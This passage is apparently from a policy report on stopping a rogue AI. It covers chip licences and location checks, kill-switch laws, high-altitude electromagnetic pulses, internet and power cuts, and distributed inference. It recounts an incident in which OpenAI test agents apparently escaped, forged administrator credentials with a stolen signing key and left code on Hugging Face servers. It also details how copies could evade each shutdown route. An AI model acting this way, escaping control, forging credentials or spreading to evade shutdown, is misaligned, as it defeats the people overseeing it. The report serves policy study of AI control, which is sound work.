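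OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it also explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its investigators used lessons from the incident to make a monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. The current monitors may be less reliable against new kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI could stop the agents because the models ran on computers it controlled. Some of the agents' code was running on other companies' machines, including Hugging Face's servers, and waiting for further commands. Once the models stopped, they could send no more commands, but the machines' owners still had to find and remove the code.

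The incident doesn't test whether someone could stop a copy of the weights running on someone else's computer, which is a different problem. It is also weak evidence about a system that tries to prevent its own shutdown, because these agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI wanted to stop them and could do so without cutting power to a building or disconnecting customers. A government would have a harder job if the company were unwilling or if hospitals depended on the model.

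### Controls inside the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip that let an authority locate it, limit it or refuse it permission to run. They could help control chips in buildings that the authority can't enter. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an operating licence for AI chips in 2024. The licence is a short file that the chip maker or a regulator signs with a secret key. A secure part of the chip checks the signature and the expiry date, and if the licence has expired, the chip stops working or slows down.

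With remote disabling, a chip runs until it receives a command to stop, so an owner can prevent the shutdown by keeping the chip offline. This doesn't work with an operating licence, because the chip can't renew the licence offline.

If a regulator stops renewing a chip's licence, the chip keeps running until the current licence expires. With 30-day licences that expire on different dates, the average wait is 15 days. Daily licences would cut it to 12 hours, but then a day's failure of the licensing service would shut down every data centre that obeys the rules. A model can be copied over a fast connection in much less than 12 hours, so licences are poorly suited to stopping one in an emergency. They could, however, keep known chips from running it again afterwards.

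Location checks are closer to use. In one version, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time between message and reply sets a limit on the distance:

*distance ≤ 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The authority would need servers nearby to tell which of two neighbouring countries a chip is in. The method also requires the chip's signing key to stay secret, since anyone with the key could send the replies from somewhere else.

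The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements by companies and location signals among the options. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found signals to be the cheapest. But the Act would not give anyone the power to disable a chip, even one that turned up in the wrong country. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, plans to propose operating licences next year, which each advanced chip would have to verify before it connects.

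Congress may pass the Chip Security Act soon. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

#### Which chips they would cover

The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, under which the duty would begin up to a year after the bill becomes law. Chips that stay in the United States are not covered, but this matters less for shutdown than it seems, because American authorities can inspect a building in Virginia without location data from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the inspections need only be "periodic".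 An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

Chips already in use are harder to control. Software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can add a location check to some of them. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it. That is a small share of the market. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the US government had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, though none had been shipped by then.

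An operating licence is harder to add after a chip has left the factory. The chip has to stop working without the licence, and an owner who doesn't want that can decline the update, as smugglers certainly would. A licence that works against an unwilling owner therefore has to be built into the chip at the factory, and older chips without one would remain usable for years.

Proposals for operating licences mostly exempt consumer chips. Otherwise, hundreds of millions of people would need permission to use their own computers, and many of those computers are sometimes offline. Some rules for AI chips might cover the fastest gaming cards, since the United States has restricted their export to China. Ordinary laptops and phones would still be exempt, as would almost any machine that could run a small model today.

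#### How ready the technology is

People in the industry disagree, at least in public, about whether even location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's own tool is better evidence than Foster's account that location checks work, at least when the customer cooperates.

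Operating licences use familiar techniques, such as the signature checks that phones and game consoles make before running software. But an AI chip sits in a building full of skilled engineers, and its owner may gain millions of dollars from bypassing the check. Barnett and colleagues rated controls on data-centre chips as technically ready. That seems right for chips that inspectors can visit, but less convincing for a licence meant to hold for years against a hostile government that can take the chips apart.

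#### The off switch as a target

Anyone who controls the licensing system, or breaks into it, can stop every chip that depends on it. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. An attacker might disable a country's AI chips at the start of a war, or threaten to do so for money. A rogue AI that obtained the signing key could issue licences to itself while shutting down the computers its pursuers needed.

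The July incident strengthens this objection. According to OpenAI, its agents obtained the signing key of an internal service and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the service accepted. A licensing authority would presumably guard its key much better, perhaps by keeping it on machines with no network connection and requiring several people to approve each use. But short licences must be renewed often, and signing new ones for millions of chips every day is difficult with a key that stays offline.

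Some designs limit the damage. If the authority can let licences expire but can't cancel them early, an attacker who takes over the service can't stop all the chips at once. With 30-day licences, one chip in thirty would stop each day while engineers repaired the service. However, the authority couldn't stop the chips quickly either.

### Which copies the law can reach

A government that can't switch off the chips itself can order someone else to stop the model. The order's effect depends on who receives it and which copies they control. These differ across the AI Kill Switch Act, California's Senate Bill 1047 and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

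| Law | Copies it reaches | Main copies it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Those run by companies that sell access to a very expensive model | Downloaded copies run by individuals, academics and smaller firms | In a House committee in November 2026 |
| SB 1047 | Those that the model's developer controls | Copies outside the developer's control | Vetoed in September 2024 |
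| Article 14 | Each system in a high-risk use, wherever it runs | The same model in other uses | Part of EU law |

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop inference and shut the system down.

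After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying such an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would verify the shutdown through audits, operating data or inspections.

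None of this would stop a copy on a stranger's computer, because the developer can't turn it off and the stranger isn't a covered company. The bill also exempts anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Most small models fall outside it too, because they cost far less than $100 million to develop, even when they learned from a model that cost that much. Officials could change the definitions each year, and would have to consider how companies make their weights available, but that wouldn't help anyone find the copies.

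The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. Its rule about customers might also exclude the research model behind most of the attack, which had no customers and so no sales. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such a case. A lawyer for the government could argue that the testing exception ended when the agents got into another company's systems. The rule about customers would be harder to argue against, although a commercial OpenAI model played a smaller part in the attack.

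Timing is another weakness, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If OpenAI had learned of this one on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last version of the model. An emergency order could come sooner, but only if officials heard about the incident some other way and determined that it had occurred.

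The final text of SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". An open-weight developer would therefore have had to switch off its own copies but not those that other people had downloaded. Earlier drafts were broader, and open-source developers objected that nobody could promise to stop copies on other people's computers. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines that certain customers used, which would have helped if a customer ignored the developer.

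When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He worried that the law could give the public a false sense of security. His objection applies equally to the AI Kill Switch Act, and it will become more serious as small models improve.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let a human supervisor halt the system in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The rule depends on how the system is used, not on the model's size, so it can apply to a small model on a local machine. But each supervisor can stop only the system they oversee. If a model misbehaves at 500 companies, someone at each company has to stop it, and a person who runs a copy for their own purposes may not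 have a stop button.

### Critics and sponsors

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act doubt that it would help in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately with such a law. He expects officials to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also thinks companies would aim for the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

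Other critics focus on who gives the order. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wants the companies to control the switch, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). In the same report, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates calls a kill switch "not enough" and asks for continuous automated monitoring. The July dates support Gates's view, since OpenAI lost far more time before the alert than after it.

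The sponsors reply that a company that can't stop its own system has no other safeguard when something goes wrong. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu presents the bill as a narrow measure that wouldn't dictate how companies build models. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers. Kennedy is partly worried about a power the bill doesn't create. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out each order itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers, though the government would still decide when to give the order.

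Both sides can cite OpenAI's response. The company acted without a government order and within a day of the alert, which supports Thierer's view that this kind of emergency doesn't call for a new law. But it overlooked one version of the model for ten days, and a month later it was still building the tools to halt its tests quickly. A law requiring companies to track every copy they run and rehearse stopping them could have helped even if no official issued an order.

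## Electromagnetic pulse against large and small electronics

Unlike a power switch or a court order, an electromagnetic pulse can work on a machine that no one has identified and whose owner won't cooperate. The pulse is a burst of radio energy strong enough to disturb or destroy electronics. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which comes from a nuclear detonation far above the ground, has the widest reach. The blast and nuclear radiation don't reach people below, but the pulse reaches all electronics in the burst's line of sight.

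### Three pulses in one

A HEMP has three parts, called E1, E2 and E3. The field strengths in the table are for the worst-hit places on the ground and come from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019). Horton works at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body. The last voltage in the table assumes an E3 field of 20 volts per kilometre.

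| Part | Lasts | Field | Voltage across 10 cm | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | About a microsecond | 50,000 V/m | 5,000 V | Electronics, and insulators on power lines |
| E2 | Up to about a second | 100 V/m | 10 V | Similar to a nearby lightning strike |
| E3 | Up to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | 0.002 V | Large transformers and the grid's voltage |

E1 is the part that threatens devices. E3 is far too weak to harm a phone, but it lasts long enough to affect power lines, where its voltage adds up along their length. At 20 volts per kilometre, the total over a 200-kilometre line is 4,000 volts. This voltage drives a nearly steady current through transformers designed for alternating current. The current can damage the transformers or make the voltage of the whole grid collapse.

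*The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains how the E1 pulse forms. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths in the same direction, and together they radiate like the current in a radio mast. The wave is powerful but carries little energy, about 0.115 joules per square metre in the standard waveform. Someone a mile from a 10-kilowatt FM radio station receives as much in three minutes. The pulse delivers that energy in tens of nanoseconds, so the heat has no time to spread and a microchip can fail.

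### Why the length of a wire matters

For a conductor of a few centimetres, a simple rule gives the most voltage that E1 can induce:

*voltage ≈ field strength × length of conductor*

A 1-centimetre antenna in a field of 50,000 volts per metre can pick up 500 volts. It usually picks up less, because only the part of the field parallel to the antenna induces a voltage along it.

Buildings weaken the field. Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB cuts the field tenfold:

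*field inside = field outside ÷ 10^(dB ÷ 20)*

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, gives a figure of 20 dB for the shielding from a building with metal siding and no windows. The same antenna picks up about 50 volts inside such a building. Masonry and concrete shield less, though still significantly.

Longer wires pick up higher voltages, but the increase levels off. Savage and colleagues calculated voltages for wires at random positions and orientations in the exposed area. A 100-metre overhead power line typically received 2,000 to 6,000 volts, depending on the height of the burst, and a 1-kilometre line received 3,000 to 7,000. Signals from the far end of a long wire fade before they arrive, so almost all the voltage comes from the nearest kilometre or so. Lines lying on the ground picked up much less, typically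 380 to 780 volts for 100 metres.

These voltages are low compared with 5,000 volts for 10 centimetres of metal because most of the exposed area gets a weak pulse. In one of Savage and colleagues' examples, the average field is about a tenth of the peak, or roughly 5,000 volts per metre. The next table compares four devices outdoors at a typical place in the exposed area. The last row assumes a case with 40 dB of shielding.

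| Device | What collects the pulse | Rough voltage | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server on long cables | 100 m of overhead line | 2,000–6,000 V | Errors likely, damage quite possible |
| Plugged-in computer | 4 m of vertical wiring | 1,200–4,000 V | Errors likely, damage depends on surge protection |
| Unplugged phone | 10 cm of metal inside it | 500 V | Probably survives |
| Phone in a metal case | The same 10 cm | 5 V | Almost certainly survives |

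The phone's voltage would be ten times higher in the worst-hit places. The worst case for power lines in a US military standard is about 2 million volts.

Voltage alone is a poor guide to damage in something as small as a phone. Even at full strength, the pulse delivers only about a thousandth of a joule over the area of a phone. A static spark from a finger can carry several times that, and manufacturers design phones to survive such sparks. Vermeer agrees that protection against static would help, but says this protection varies widely between devices and is hard to predict. Parts of a chip are also so small that very little energy can destroy them if it gets past the protection.

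A pulse can also do more damage to a device that is on, because it can open a path for the device's own electricity, which then burns out a component that the pulse alone would not have damaged. Savage and colleagues suggest switching equipment off before an expected pulse, and preferably unplugging it from long cables too. A spare laptop stored in a cupboard is already off and unplugged.

A metal case protects electronics well only if it has no gaps and no wires passing through its wall, because such a wire carries the pulse inside.

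The server in the table is more like one in an ordinary office than one in a modern data centre. Large data centres often have metal or concrete shells, and much of their network runs on optical fibre, which doesn't conduct the pulse. Vermeer thinks such buildings may shield their contents especially well. The power supply, cooling controls and backup generators are more likely to be the weak points, so a pulse could shut the site down while leaving most of the AI chips intact.

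### What happened to real equipment

Engineers can rarely expose a whole system to a realistic pulse, because the pulse would have to cover the device and perhaps hundreds of metres of cable, and would also reach everything else nearby. Most tests instead connect a pulse generator to one of the device's ports and raise the voltage step by step. The results are in volts at the port, and converting them to field strengths requires assumptions about the cables.

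Savage and colleagues describe tests of this kind that their firm, Metatech, ran for the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to assess the threat. The organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid chose which equipment mattered most. The only experience with actual HEMPs is from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union set off nuclear weapons at high altitude. In the table, an upset is an error that does no permanent damage and often needs only a restart.

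| Exposed equipment | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Street lights, alarms and a microwave telephone link in Hawaii, 1962 | Burst 1,400 km away | Some lights failed, alarms went off, the link went down |
| Soviet power and telephone lines, diesel generators, 1962 | Bursts over land | Insulators broke, generators failed, a buried line failed more than 600 km away |
| Two electromechanical relays from substations | Up to 8,000 V at a port | Minor sparks, no failures |
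| A modern electronic relay | Up to the generator's maximum | No damage, but repeatable upsets |
| Computers and similar electronics, over many tests | Often up to about 5,000 V | Damage typically at several thousand volts, sometimes below 1,000, sometimes none |

The electromechanical relays did better than most newer equipment, which suggests that the equipment of 1962 would also have been tougher than today's. But good protection can make up for much of the difference. The modern relay, whose maker had protected most of its ports, suffered no permanent damage.

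These results could overstate how well devices survive, because a real pulse would hit all of a device's ports at once and the tests hit only one. They could also understate survival for equipment indoors or far from the burst. Savage and colleagues say that engineers often can't predict a system's failure voltage to within a factor of ten, or even which part will fail.

For devices without long cables, they rely on judgement where they have no test results. They doubt that an electronic wristwatch would have much trouble, or that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop. They also reject the popular idea that every device in a country, or even in a small region, would fail at once.

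An upset affects an AI model no more than a brief power cut would, because the weights stay on the disk. Damage to the computer may also leave them intact. If the pulse enters through the mains lead and destroys the power supply, the drive may still be readable, and someone can move it to another computer.

### How badly the grid would fail

The grid's long wires make it a much easier target than a phone, but experts disagree about how long the grid would take to recover. A three-year study by EPRI (2019) combined laboratory tests with pulse scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Power Magazine, EPRI concluded that a HEMP could significantly damage the grid's electronics and even cause a regional voltage collapse, but found no support for warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. Vermeer notes that EPRI's experiments also showed that buildings and surge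 protectors can reduce damage even when the field is strong.

*Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), by the US military's Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, praised some of this work but rejected the study's method and conclusions as a basis for policy. It warned that the grid would lack effective protection if the government relied on them. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), a version of the same critique, traces it to a meeting of nearly 200 specialists from the armed forces, government, universities and industry. Radasky (2014), of Metatech, is also more pessimistic than EPRI, arguing in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* that one burst could shut down the exposed grids, which would disrupt communications, transport, emergency services, food and water.

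Both sides have a financial interest. EPRI's members represent about 90% of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States, according to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate, and would have to pay for much of the protection. Metatech sells studies of the threat.

EPRI's reassuring result is also limited in scope. The study modelled a single burst, as EEI, the utilities' trade association, notes in *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, and it looked only at the transmission system, the high-voltage part of the grid. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton himself warns against concluding that EPRI has "solved the HEMP problem". A pulse would also hit power stations, local distribution lines and customers' equipment.

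Grid operators could take some steps to prepare. Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies*, look for ways to use existing control-room software to limit E3's effects. A government that set off the pulse could warn its operators beforehand, which an enemy would not do. But a warning that reaches thousands of utility staff could also reach the AI or the people sheltering it.

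### How many bursts it would take

Vermeer's paper is the most direct assessment of a HEMP as a weapon against AI. He told Vox that people discussing such emergencies "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without working out how effective they would be. He examines three options: a HEMP, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. He chose them because they might work worldwide and because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and microwave weapons, which he judged hard to use on a global scale.

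Vermeer assumes an extreme scenario in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and presents an imminent and catastrophic danger. He also supposes that the AI might keep working without people to maintain it.

He estimates that one burst produces a field above 75% of the peak over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million, so the division is short:

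*8,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per burst = 80 bursts*

This is in the middle of his range of 50 to 100. He makes a similar calculation for the world, which has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of that land would take 150 bursts, and all of it would take 1,500.

All of these numbers depend on the areas fitting together without overlapping. In Savage and colleagues' maps, the strongest field forms a crescent on one side of the point below the burst, and a spot on the other side has almost no field. Crescents don't fit together neatly, so full coverage would probably take more bursts. Each burst also disturbs the upper atmosphere, which must recover before the next one. Nobody knows how long that takes. If it took ten minutes and the bursts had to go one at a time, 80 of them would take about 13 hours, and someone could copy a small model to a phone and put the phone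 away within the first hour.

The weak pulse around each strong area matters more for the power grid people rely on than for phones. In Savage and colleagues' example, one burst exposes about 3 million square kilometres to some level of E1, which is 30 times the area that gets a strong field. If 80 such bursts covered the contiguous United States, a town in the middle of the country would be within reach of about 30 of them. Most of those pulses would be too weak to do much to a phone, but each would induce voltage in the town's power lines and the control cables at its substation. EPRI's study covers only a single burst, so it offers little evidence about what would still work after repeated pulses.

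### Four assumptions, applied to small devices

Vermeer argues that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse could be a viable response only if four assumptions all hold, which he thinks may be extremely unlikely. Small hardware makes each assumption harder to satisfy.

He first asks whether a peak-strength pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that the AI uses, and he thinks nobody can find out without setting off a real one. Damage to phones and laptops is even more doubtful than damage to data centres, because many are indoors, running on batteries and not connected to any cable. At 75% of the peak, a 1-centimetre antenna picks up at most 375 volts outdoors and about 38 in a metal-clad building. Some small devices would surely fail, but eradicating the AI requires nearly all of them to fail.

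The United States would also need enough weapons and ways to deliver them. Vermeer thinks this is plausible if the targets are a nation's data centres. Against copies on personal computers, the bursts would have to cover every place where a copy might be. Suppose that 10,000 computers hold a copy, that 9,000 of them are in the tenth of the world's land that gets a strong pulse, and that the pulse destroys 90% of those 9,000. These assumptions are generous for an attack on targets whose locations are unknown, and 1,900 copies would still remain.

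The pulse must also harm the AI more than it harms people. Vermeer worries that an AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people had lost the power, telephones and computers they needed to fight it. Small devices worsen this problem because they can still work after the grid fails, while hospitals and waterworks depend on it. FERC's *Executive Summary*, from a series of reports for the US energy regulator, identifies substation communications as particularly vulnerable to HEMP. Repair crews would need those links to restore power. Planners could not spare the transformers by using E1 alone, because E3 follows within moments.

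Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. An American warhead that exploded over a foreign country and crippled its infrastructure would look to that country's government like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer says that even partner countries might respond in kind. A government might need only a few bursts over its own territory to disable data centres there, though the effects could still cross its borders. Disabling copies on personal computers worldwide would also require bursts over rival countries, probably spread across many hours while radar operators around the world watched.

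Explaining the plan to other governments first would reduce this risk, but a country could then no longer use a HEMP quickly and alone, which is one of its main attractions. Governments that trusted one another enough to accept dozens of nuclear detonations overhead could presumably agree to cut the power at their own data centres instead. Vermeer prefers such measures wherever the targets are known. These measures would do little about unknown copies on laptops, but most of those copies would probably survive the pulse too.

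### What the surviving devices could still do

Small devices that survive the pulse might not be much use to a rogue AI at first. A laptop under heavy load runs for a few hours on its battery, and a generator or solar panel would support only part of the computing the AI had before. If telephone exchanges and internet routers were down, copies in different towns couldn't coordinate, spread or look things up online. Broken parts would be hard to replace while factories and transport were stopped. The pulse could therefore contain a surviving AI for some weeks.

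The best argument for using a HEMP against an AI on small hardware is that it could cut off the copies' power, and this depends on the damage to the grid. If EPRI is right and a region recovers fairly soon, people suffer less harm but the copies get their power back sooner. If the pessimists are right, the containment lasts much longer, but people also go much longer without running water and working hospitals. People would have to find any surviving copies before the power returned, without many of the computers and networks they needed for the search.

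## Cutting the internet and the power supply

A government could also try to stop a rogue AI by disconnecting computers from the internet or the power grid, without damaging them. Like an electromagnetic pulse, both measures work on machines that nobody has identified, but people can reverse them.

Cutting the internet stops copies of a model from spreading, exchanging messages or receiving commands online. It also cuts off the websites, rented servers and online accounts that an AI agent needs for much of its work. But it doesn't stop a model that is stored entirely on a device. A phone in flight mode can run a 4B model as fast as before, and its owner can still copy the file to another phone by cable. Home and office networks also keep working, so copies in the same building could still communicate.

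### Three ways to cut the internet

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to. If a network withdraws these announcements, its neighbours no longer have a route for data to those addresses. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to go offline during mass protests, and they withdrew most of the country's routes in under an hour. But one provider stayed online for several more days, and some Egyptians connected to foreign providers over telephone lines.

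Vermeer considers how the United States might shut down the internet worldwide in the same way. It would need control of most of the Tier 1 networks, the backbone companies that can reach the entire internet through no-fee agreements with one another. There is no official list of them, and he thinks most are outside the United States. The shutdown might take minutes, as in Egypt, but the government would first have to persuade or coerce companies in several countries to act together. If it controlled only the American ones, it might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, which would help only if the AI was still on only one side of the border.

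Some connections would remain even if every Tier 1 network withdrew its routes. Vermeer notes that about 200,000 smaller networks would also have to withdraw theirs before the whole internet became unreachable. He expects monitoring systems to detect the change and perhaps reverse it automatically, and he thinks a capable AI might set up new routes through equipment it controlled.

A more secure version of the protocol, BGPSec, could reduce the number of organisations that a government has to control. Networks that use it check route announcements against certificates, so whoever controls the top certificate could revoke the Tier 1 networks' certificates and make other networks reject their routes. But few networks use BGPSec. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of companies in a routing-security scheme, in which only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

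A government could instead attack the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the directory, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers DNS an easier target than BGP, though all 12 operators would have to shut down their servers at nearly the same time.

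The effect would be slow because many other servers keep copies of the directory. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day, which is long enough to copy a 1-terabyte model about ten times over a gigabit connection. Software can also connect without names if it has the numerical addresses, and a list of 10,000 addresses takes only 40 kilobytes. Losing DNS might therefore hinder people more than it hinders a capable AI, because people rarely know any addresses.

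Disconnecting cables is more robust, since no software can send data through an unplugged cable. Networks connect at internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. There are over 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. He considers it physically impossible in any reasonable time.

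Disconnecting the busiest sites would be easier. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. But data could still travel over satellites, links within countries and the private cables of large internet companies, so traffic would slow down rather than stop.

A slower internet hinders the spread of large models much more than small ones. Suppose the remaining links are so congested that each computer gets 1 megabit per second. Copying a 1-terabyte model would then take three months, a 5-gigabyte model 11 hours, and a page of text a fraction of a second. Gruetzemacher argues that disrupting a rogue AI doesn't require a complete shutdown, though he expects the AI to keep spreading. His claim about disruption is most convincing for large models, and his prediction of continued spread is most convincing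 for small ones.

### Large models held in pieces

Cutting the internet most disrupts distributed inference, in which a large model split across many computers needs the network to generate each token.

In the usual arrangement for slow networks, each computer holds several consecutive layers of the model. The first computer runs the latest token through its layers and sends the result to the second, which runs that result through its own layers and passes the output on. The last computer works out the next token and sends it back to the first. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, in which a user's software finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers.

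The computers exchange very little data. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a 30B model in which each result sent between computers was about 13 kilobytes per token. The delay between computers matters more, because they can't start on the next token until the previous one has passed through all of them.

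For example, twenty home computers with 32-gigabyte gaming cards could hold the 1.05T model from earlier, with about 26 gigabytes of it on each card. If data takes 40 milliseconds to get from one computer to the next, the minimum time per token is:

*20 links × 0.04 seconds = 0.8 seconds*

The twentieth link runs back to the first computer. The gaming cards need only about 14 milliseconds in total to read the weights for each token, so network delays take up 98% of the running time. A thousand-word answer takes at least 17 minutes, compared with about 18 seconds without those delays.

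Software can shorten the wait by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one trip. Cunningham (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, using models split between a local computer and a rented one. Each trip produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens on average, although one produced seven when the model was writing code. An average of 1.25 tokens per trip would reduce the 0.8-second wait to 0.64 seconds.

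Several teams have measured how fast split models run. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested their system on gaming cards in separate data centres by replaying real conversations with ChatGPT. The table compares their result with those of the other systems. For Petals, it uses the speed Cunningham reports.

| System | Model | Machines | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues, 2022 | 176B | A chain of consumer computers | About 1 token/s |
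| Tong and colleagues, 2025 | 32B | Seven gaming cards, on average 10 ms apart | 0.40 replies/s in total |
| Cunningham, 2026 | 12B | Two computers, 80 ms for a round trip | 8–9 tokens/s |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 30B | Three cards in California, New Jersey and Canada | 108 tokens/s over 32 conversations |

The last speed comes to about 3.4 tokens per second for each conversation. That is slow for a person waiting for an answer, but a system with many separate jobs can run them at the same time, so only the total speed matters.

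These results probably overstate how well distributed inference would work at home. The three recent systems ran models far smaller than 1.05T on short chains of mostly rented machines. When Chen and colleagues limited the connections to 20 megabits per second, like a slow home line, three gaming cards produced 67 tokens per second in total. In another of their tests, network transfers took 57% of the time when the cards were in three American states and 18% when they were in one data centre. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *DeServe* that spreading a model between machines across the United States cut its total output by 58%.

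Adding computers to the chain doesn't make it faster. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), a technical post by Prime Intellect, a company that pools computers for AI, explains that twice as many computers have room for twice as many conversations, but each token must pass through twice as many machines, so total output stays about the same. Tong and colleagues design their system to use as few machines per chain as possible, because each extra link adds more time than the extra machine saves.

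People have still run very large models this way. In June 2025 Prime Intellect invited the public to contribute hardware, from a single gaming card to a data-centre cluster, to help run DeepSeek-R1, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), the aim was to produce training data, for which slow individual answers matter little.

A long chain is also fragile. If each home computer is online 95% of the time, all 20 are online together only 36% of the time. A spare computer for each part would raise this to 95%. Tong and colleagues use software that reassigns layers when a machine leaves. But a replacement that doesn't already have its 26 gigabytes of weights needs about 35 minutes to download them at 100 megabits per second.

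A widespread internet cut would defeat these precautions. If it disconnected half of all homes at random, even a chain with a spare for every part would have only a 0.3% chance of staying complete. An existing network of thousands of computers might form new chains from those still online. A total cut would stop every chain at once, except those whose computers are in the same building and can communicate over the local network.

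Cutting the internet connection therefore works well against a large model split across computers in different places, but does little against a small model running on one machine. It will become less useful if models keep shrinking. Once one gaming card can hold what now takes seventeen, the owner has no reason to split the model.

### Running without the grid

Unlike an internet cut, a power cut can stop a model stored entirely on one machine. Grid operators can disconnect a town within minutes, and in many countries they can disconnect a single home through its smart meter. If they don't know which homes have copies, they have to cut off whole regions. The power cut then stops the models only until their owners find another source of electricity, which is easier if their machines use less power.

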